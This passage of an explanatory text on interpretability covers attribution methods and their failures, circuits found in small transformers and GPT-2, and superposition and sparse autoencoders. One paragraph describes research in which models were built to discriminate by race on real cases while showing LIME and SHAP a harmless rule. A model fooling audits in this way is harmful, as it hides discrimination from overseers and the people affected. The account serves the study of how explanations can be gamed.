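This misreading of zeros occurs in serious research. In 2021, Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to judge the rules that decide who may join a cancer trial, and concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. That may be true in their data, but a value near zero doesn't establish it.

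### Maps that survive random weights

People often judged saliency maps by whether they looked right, such as whether they outlined the bird in a photo. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, which destroyed what it had learned. An explanation of the trained network should change drastically when this happens.

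The maps from plain gradients changed when the network was randomized, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from gradients at one of the network's last layers. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed the test. The maps from both failing methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

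With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, so a pixel that had counted for the bird might now count against it. The method multiplies a gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map partly reproduces the picture regardless of the gradient. In images of white digits on black, with a black baseline, every background pixel scores exactly zero, even in an untrained network.

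In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels on images of digits and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks had learned nothing about the relation between images and labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the digit's shape explained the network's answer.

Later work narrowed the conclusion. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object and so produce similar maps. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects and trained networks to label only one. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the labeled object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Another replication, *Investigating sanity checks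 for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified is sensitive to random weights.

The test remains useful as a minimum requirement, and researchers still apply it to new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it on HiT, an image model designed to show people what each patch contributes, and reported that randomizing the weights greatly changed the maps. But passing the test proves little, because even a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass, since different weights would give different speckle.

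### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They seldom compared scores directly, since the methods use different scales. They worried when two methods picked different top inputs, ranked the top inputs differently or gave the same input opposite signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

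Krishna and colleagues measured the disagreement between six explanation methods on tables, news articles and photographs. One network used only seven inputs to predict the risk category that COMPAS would assign to a defendant. Even so, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words at the same rank. In photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which large patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings). But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked single pixels.

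Some of this disagreement is harmless. On the tables, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed strongly. The rent model shows why one might expect this. Its gradient is 12 for floor area and 80 for the balcony, so the balcony ranks first. Multiplying by the inputs gives 600 and 80, so floor area ranks first. The first ranking orders inputs by the effect of one more unit, and the second by their share of the total. Even a transparent linear model has both rankings, and they conflict only if someone calls both of them "importance".

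Practitioners didn't resolve disagreements this way. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half of them from industry, and asked which they would rely on. A third of the reasons concerned the method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recent its paper was. Another third concerned how well the explanation matched the person's intuition, which is a risky standard because an explanation of a faulty model ought to look wrong. When asked about their own work, 14 participants said they encountered disagreements. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two used some measure of how well an explanation matches the model. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86% refers to the 12 people in the first two groups.

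*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Practitioners would then not have to choose between methods, but agreement, such as SHAP and integrated gradients both giving each switch a score of 0, doesn't guarantee that an explanation supports the conclusion people draw from it.

### Attributions that fit opposite behaviours

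In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the problem with the switch network is general. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity requires that in an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, each input gets the same score as it would if its curve were the whole model.

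With a single input, the idea behind the proof is simple. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and two small networks:

f(x) = ReLU(x)

g(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both f and g output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1. But at x = 1, f is rising, whereas g is falling after reaching 1.5 at x = 0.5. If x were an applicant's income and the output the chance of a loan, earning slightly more would help under f and hurt under g, and the attribution can't distinguish the two. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because the same curves can be part of a larger additive model.

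Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a model can combine any score with any behaviour near the input, because its behaviour further away can be adjusted until it produces that score. Suppose a user tries to tell from a score whether the output rises or falls with an input. Across all the models that a reasonably flexible network can represent, the user's guaranteed success rates on rising models and on falling models add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

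The theorem is about guarantees, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and compared this with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case, both at predicting which direction would raise the output and at identifying which inputs it was sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. No method did much better than guessing on images, although the test treated every pixel as a separate input, which is a harsh way to judge a map that people read as a whole.

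Gradients are guaranteed to be correct for small enough changes to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, which takes only two runs for the switch network. They calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out, with over 90% reliability, whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a model, as long as the output can't change faster than the input.

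### Judging a method on a stated task

SHAP's defenders can fairly reply that it was designed to divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, which it does exactly. In their view, the mistake is using it to predict the effect of changing an input, which it was never meant to do.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, develop a general version of this position. An explanation summarises a complicated function, much as an average summarises a dataset, and a summary is useful if people know which question it answers. They think that counterfactual explanations and anchors meet this standard, but attributions don't. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the output, which for the switch network is "turn off either switch". An anchor is a rule,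 such as "income below 20,000", under which nearly all cases get the same output. Attribution methods are all supposed to measure which inputs are important, but their results diverge, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a procedure for stating an explanation's task and testing the explanation against it. Researchers should declare which questions the explanation has to answer, measure how often it answers them correctly, and run the same method on a network with random weights for comparison. The title refers to a brain scan in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people because the analysts had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. The paper extends the concern behind Adebayo and colleagues' test to other methods of studying networks, including some that examine their internal parts.

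In medicine, critics have called post hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they only approximate what a model does. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that they are still valuable. Approximation is a weak objection by itself, since LIME's approximate list of words was good enough to reveal the newsgroup model's flaw. A stronger objection is that users often can't tell which inputs the approximation holds for.

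*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for data in tables. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions for other cases more than the prediction alone does. Suppose a user learns that the gradient of a rent model at one flat is 12 euros per square metre. If the model could be any smooth function, the gradient doesn't narrow down the prediction for a flat that is 10 square metres larger, because the curve might bend sharply in between. If the user also knows that the gradient changes by at most 0.1 for each extra square metre, the predicted rent for the larger flat must be between 115 and 125 euros higher.

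Günther and colleagues proved similar results for several methods. SHAP and anchors are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size but informative for trees of limited depth. Counterfactual explanations are uninformative for smooth functions in general but become informative if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. The researchers conclude that explanations of complex models may still be fine for exploring data or finding bugs, where a person will check the result anyway, but not for legal or safety decisions that rely on them directly. They suspect that only models that are already simple allow useful explanations of this kind for every case. If so, attributions are most reliable for models like those that Belle and Papantonis think don't need them.

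### Attributions for language models

The problem of unnatural inputs is worse for language models. LIME and SHAP delete random words from a sentence, which produces text that nobody would write, and a model's response to it may be a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary text. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised the same concern about altered images. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit the difference between real and artificial inputs. They built models that discriminated by race on real cases but used a harmless rule on the artificial variants, so LIME and SHAP reported the harmless rule.

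*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) responds by changing the model. It calls an attribution faithful if the scores predict what happens when someone alters the input and the model encountered such alterations in training. For ordinary models, gradients fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, while people care about whole words, and methods that delete words fail the second. A developer can meet the second condition by training the model on text with words masked out, so that a missing word is a normal input. This gives up the main attraction of post hoc methods, that they work on any finished model.

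Other studies apply attribution methods to a language model's internal features instead of its words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested 116 features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary. It scored the features with SHAP and integrated gradients, then strengthened or weakened each one inside the model to measure its actual effect. The scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on for any single feature. They did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. The weights of a simple linear model trained on the same features predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

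## Reverse-engineering small networks and single circuits

An attribution doesn't explain the calculation between input and output. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study that calculation by trying to work out what a network's internal parts do and how they combine to produce the output. For the switch network, this meant working out the rule "exactly one switch is on" from nine numbers. The most complete success with a trained network involves a task that is almost as easy to state.

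### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 150 − 113, or 37. The network has one attention layer and one feedforward layer of 512 neurons. Each number enters as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 follows 5. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

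The network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves as an input number increased. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that only six of 56 possible frequencies mattered in the embeddings. The rest of the network used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle. At frequency 14, moving from one number to the next takes 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. Ignoring complete turns, this puts 50 at 70 degrees, 100 at 140 degrees and 37 at 210 degrees. Since 70 + 140 = 210, adding the angles for 50 and 100 gives the angle for 37. That is the right answer when counting restarts at 0 after 112, and the restart needs no separate step.

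The network works with the coordinates of these points rather than the angles. If k is the frequency and w = 2πk/113, the calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding replaces a with cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b with cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and feedforward layers combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
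3. The final weights give every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc).

The third step is a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. At frequency 14, for example, eight steps make almost a complete turn, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the one that is off by 8 totals 1.4.

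The second step requires multiplication, which attention can provide. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the information from other tokens by attention weights, which set how much it draws on each token. In two of this network's four heads, the information and the attention weights are both approximately waves of the same frequency, so their product contains terms such as cos(wa)·cos(wb).

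### Testing the explanation

The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each candidate answer to each pair of inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that five waves of the predicted form account for 95% of the variation in these scores. A close fit doesn't prove that the network depends on the waves, so they also used ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes.

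Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores sharply increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the part that the explanation left out was slightly harmful. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 neurons with simple formulas, each built from waves of a single frequency. This raised the loss by 3% but didn't affect accuracy.

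Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method but with different sets of three or four frequencies. As with NETtalk, the numbers differed between networks, but the same higher-level description applied to all of them.

The explanation also accounted for a sudden improvement during training. The network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, but did badly on other pairs until around the 10,000th pass. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how well those frequencies did by themselves in earlier versions. That performance had been improving long before the jump, which came when training removed the memorised answers. The gradual improvement wasn't visible from the network's outputs alone. The researchers still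 couldn't predict when the jump would happen.

### A different method for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn a different algorithm. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and fixed the attention proportions in some of them, so that attention could no longer multiply waves together. These networks also place the numbers on circles, but then take the midpoint between the two inputs' positions.

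A clock face shows how this helps. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards the 2, as does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies on the opposite side, towards the 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a twelve-hour clock, and all three midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line, so finding which line the midpoint is on gives the answer. Zhong and colleagues compare the regions around these lines to slices of pizza, and call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock.

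The pizza algorithm has to treat opposite sides of the circle alike, which requires absolute values instead of multiplication. Two ReLUs are enough for that, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But pairs of opposite numbers cause trouble. On the clock face, 5 + 11 is 4 and 6 + 12 is 6, yet both midpoints are at the centre. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but the midpoint of a nearly opposite pair is close to the centre and its direction is hard to detect. The score for each answer therefore has an extra factor that shrinks for such pairs:

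|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the algorithms apart. When they restricted a network with fixed attention to one of its circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75%. The network got only 32.8% of sums right with one circle but every sum right with all six, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

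When Zhong and colleagues gradually allowed attention to vary, the networks' algorithm changed fairly abruptly from the pizza to the clock. Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. The well-known explanation of modular addition therefore doesn't cover most of the networks in these experiments, even though they all do the same sums.

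Whether the clock and pizza algorithms are different depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and combining the frequencies identifies the correct one.

Researchers may also miss a pattern in a network's weights because they use the wrong mathematical tool. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent mess came from analyzing them with a Fourier transform suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of these numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵,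 which is 5. With a transform based on such exponents, only a few frequencies stand out.

### Neurons as rectangles

Nanda and colleagues described what the feedforward layer takes in and puts out, but not how its ReLUs compute the outputs from the inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for pizza networks. The midpoint's angle is half the sum's angle, so the layer has to double it.

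Each neuron takes in a wave shifted by some angle φ, and its outgoing weights form a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. Leaving aside the length of the midpoint, the neuron with shift φ adds ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) to the score for answer c. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is

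∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles missed the exact area by only 3% to 5%.

This explanation doesn't give the neurons individual meanings like those in the switch network. A single rectangle gives little information about the sum, so Lipton's decomposability is hard to apply even to one of the best-understood trained networks.

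### Understanding measured by proofs

Before this work, researchers had run the layer on every possible pair of inputs to confirm that it doubles the angle, a check that requires no understanding of the layer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this observation into the standard that someone who understands why a network works should be able to prove it is accurate without trying every input. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

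They tested the idea on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feedforward layer, that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number one lower, and copies what it attends to into the output. If the other three numbers are far below the largest, they have so little influence that a proof can assume the worst about them and still show that the network answers correctly, so one check covers many inputs.

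| Basis of the proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Dividing the network into its main parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Using the explanation in more detail | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks' true accuracy is 99.9%, so the shorter proofs guarantee far less than the networks achieve. Among short proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely, which supports the idea that proofs measure understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the test applies to explanations found by any method.

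But a good explanation can still yield a weak guarantee. Every network contains small irregularities that the explanation leaves out. In practice they mostly cancel, but anyone writing a proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way unless they can show otherwise. When Gross and colleagues tried one such proof, the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. Similarly, Yip and colleagues could quickly prove only that the error in the area was at most 48% to 70%, when it was really 3% to 5%. The standard may therefore be stricter than necessary for predicting or correcting a network.

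### A circuit in GPT-2

For language models, researchers have usually settled for explaining one narrow behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model tends to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple rule that would produce this answer is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. The researchers identified a circuit of 26 heads that seems to follow this rule.

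| Kind of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", draw on the first one and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token heads | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that record to signal the repeat as well |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the text, pass on the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
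| Name mover heads | At the end, draw on "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Do the same as name movers but lower the name's score |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the regular name movers are switched off |

Wang and colleagues found these heads using a form of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on the original text and on a similar one with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", which has no repeated name and hence no obvious answer. They then reran the original text but gave one head the activation it had on the similar text. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrank, the head had been carrying relevant information. Their version, path patching, changes the activation only along a chosen route to another part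 of the model. They worked backwards from the output, finding first the name movers, then the heads that influenced those, and so on.

They measured success by how much higher GPT-2 scored the right name than the wrong one. The gap averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name scored higher in 99.3% of texts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model gets only 79.7% right, which suggests that its highest-scoring next word is often neither name. The circuit explains how the model chooses between the two names better than it explains what the model will write.

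### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Switching off every head outside the circuit left an average gap of 3.10, or 87% of the original. Wang and colleagues call the closeness of these two figures faithfulness. The score depends on how the heads are switched off. Later parts of the model may rely on an activation's usual value, so instead of setting it to zero, they replaced it with its average over texts with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original texts would have kept the information that some name appears twice, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to work out.

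The switch network shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter, even when the proposed circuit stays the same. Suppose someone proposes that the network's first neuron alone is the circuit. If we set the second neuron to zero, the outputs for the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and three of them are correct. If we set it to its average of 0.25, the outputs are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and none is correct.

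A circuit can also score well with parts missing. When the researchers switched off all the name movers in the circuit's first version, the gap fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's gap, closer than the final circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, completeness, which requires that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model have the same effect. They couldn't try every combination of heads, as the hardness of circuit discovery would suggest. Random combinations revealed no serious problem, but a deliberate search found some for which the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, nearly the whole original gap.

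Despite these gaps, the explanation led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating the right name should make it choose the wrong one. The researchers tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely in 23% of texts, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead reduced the figure to 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. They also left the feedforward layers unexplained, although GPT-2 can't do the task if all of them after the first are switched off.

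### The microprocessor test

In the cases so far, nobody knew the right explanation in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested methods from brain research on the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, whose design is fully known. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor and disable any of them, the same full access that people have to an artificial neural network.

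Disabling transistors one at a time made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The rest mattered only for some games, because they carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only those games happened to need. It would therefore be a mistake to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Other transistors became more active when the screen was brighter, though they had no direct role in setting its brightness. One analysis correctly picked out the clock signal that keeps the chip in step, and another found real connections between its parts. But none of the methods revealed how the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to the unit that does the arithmetic.

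The comparison is somewhat unfair to work on circuits. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that a correct guess about its structure would have been fairly easy to test. Studies of modular addition meet both conditions, since the task is narrow and the trigonometric formulas give precise predictions. The GPT-2 study meets the first, but its backup heads show that disabling parts can still mislead, since the 5% drop alone would have made the name movers seem almost irrelevant.

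### When several explanations pass

Even if a precise guess passes its tests, other explanations may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a computer could list every candidate explanation. One of their examples computes XOR, the same function as the switch network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

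They found many circuits in it that gave the right answers with everything else removed, and several ways to interpret the neurons of each circuit. Even the hand-made switch network can be interpreted in two ways. Its first neuron outputs 0, 1 or 2. Someone might take 1 and 2 to mean "at least one switch is on", so that the second neuron is needed to rule out the case where both are on. Someone else might take only 1 to mean "yes", in which case the first neuron has already found the answer and the second just adjusts the final number. Both interpretations fit the activations for all four inputs.

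Patching can fail to decide between such accounts. Méloux and colleagues started from candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. They copied activations between runs and checked whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Even when a perfect score was required, two different algorithms passed, each in several places in the network. The data could not determine which algorithm was correct, just as the rent data could not determine the weights for two identical columns of floor area.

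XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few chances to rule out rival explanations. Modular addition, with 12,769 input pairs, is a more demanding test, and Zhong and colleagues could distinguish the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms there. But larger networks also allow many more candidate explanations, too many to list. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could do without a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a network. Finding out which algorithm the network uses would require stricter tests.

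Passing a test is also weak evidence for an explanation if explanations of untrained networks can pass it too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that sparse autoencoders, and even tests that intervene on activations, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes using such networks for comparison and treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state how uncertain the explanation is, check whether the evidence could single out one answer, and compare the explanation with specific alternatives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes growing demands for reproducible and falsifiable claims.

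Some of the work on modular addition already comes close to this. Zhong and colleagues compared two explicit formulas on the same network, and Nanda and colleagues repeated their analysis on networks with different starting weights. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head GPT-2 circuit with one simpler circuit. A fuller test would also apply the same search to a copy of GPT-2 with random weights and check how convincing the resulting circuit was.

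## Finding readable units in large networks

Researchers needed 26 attention heads to explain how GPT-2 chooses between two names. A language model does so many other things that nobody could understand it by finding a separate circuit for each. Programmers solve a similar problem by learning what a program's variables stand for and following what the code does with them, instead of running it on every possible input. Chris Olah applied this idea to networks in an essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work. He extended the comparison between a network and a compiled program by treating neurons as the program's variables. If the comparison holds, understanding any larger calculation depends on knowing what the neurons stand for. Otherwise, researchers can only give a neuron's address, such as layer 28, neuron 2,760, which is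 what Marcus meant by "geography".

### A neuron for cats and cars

Image networks were a good place to look for meanings, because a person can look at the pictures that activate a neuron most and see what they have in common. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI examined InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Some of its neurons seemed to have plain meanings. One responded to cars, and its incoming weights fit that meaning because they favoured windows in the upper part of the picture and wheels in the lower part.

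Other neurons were hard to understand because they responded to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The most famous one responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, so someone who sees only that it is active can't tell which the photograph shows. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret. If two connected neurons have five unrelated meanings each, the one weight between them could represent any of 25 relationships.

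The car neuron connected to several neurons in the next layer that otherwise responded mostly to dogs. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this arrangement, which they called superposition, as a way of saving space. Photographs seldom contain both a car and a dog, so the network could spread its representation of cars across a set of dog neurons, and later layers could recover it from the combination.

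### More features than neurons

*The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates superposition with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but 10,000 form about 50 million. If a photograph shows a cat on a chair, all three neurons fire, just as they would if the picture also contained bread, so the scheme works only when few features are present at once.

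Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), also on the Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list of hidden values h and then restore the original:

h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

The grid of weights W gives each feature a direction in the space of hidden values h. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, gives how far h points in each of those directions. When most features were usually present, the networks stored only the most important ones, each in its own dimension, and dropped the rest. When most features were usually absent, the networks stored more features than they had hidden values, often with directions that formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

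A pentagon fits five features into two hidden values. Suppose each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the five directions are 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. If each direction has a squared length of 1.45 and the constant b is −0.45, the network restores these values:

| Features that are on | Restored 1 | Restored 2 | Restored 3 | Restored 4 | Restored 5 |
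|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is on, the network recovers it exactly. The constant cancels the overlap with the neighbours, and the ReLU removes the negative values. When features 1 and 3 are both on, the network fails to recover either and gives feature 2 a small positive value, though it is off. But if each feature is on in 1% of cases, independently of the others, two or more are on in only about one case in 1,000. Each hidden value on its own would look polysemantic, because several features raise or lower it.

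The terms "polysemantic" and "superposition" are easy to confuse. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that superposition is one hypothesis about why researchers observe polysemantic neurons. A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has at least as many neurons as features. For example, it might store two features, A and B, in two neurons as A + B and A − B. Both neurons respond to both features, yet later layers can recover A exactly by adding the two activations and halving the result.

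### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its features as overlapping directions, researchers need some way to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites the first network's activations as sums of a few items from it. In its standard form, it does this in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc·(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec·f + b_pre

Here x is a list of activations from the original network, and x′ is the autoencoder's copy of it. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary items, each a direction of length 1. The list f, usually much longer than x, gives the amount of each item in the mixture. Training adjusts all these weights and constants to minimize

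loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is a penalty for using dictionary items, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Without it, the autoencoder could combine hundreds of items for every input, and none of them would have to mean anything.

Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct the activations exactly by using 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or 5 of the third alone, with a penalty of 5λ. Using the third direction alone therefore gives a lower loss. This is the right choice if the activations came from one feature, but if they came from two separate features that often occur together, the dictionary has merged them.

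Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They found items that responded to Arabic script, DNA sequences and God. The model's own neurons were harder to interpret. On a scale up to 14, the median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In 2024, Anthropic built a dictionary of 34 million items for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One item responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to photographs of it. OpenAI built a dictionary of 16 million items for GPT-4 the same year.

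### What the copies leave out

An explanation based on an autoencoder describes the autoencoder's copy of the activations, so the copy needs to be accurate. Researchers can test this by feeding the copy to the later layers in place of the original. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a single autoencoder, even one of the best then available, usually made a language model predict text as poorly as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Studying a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse.

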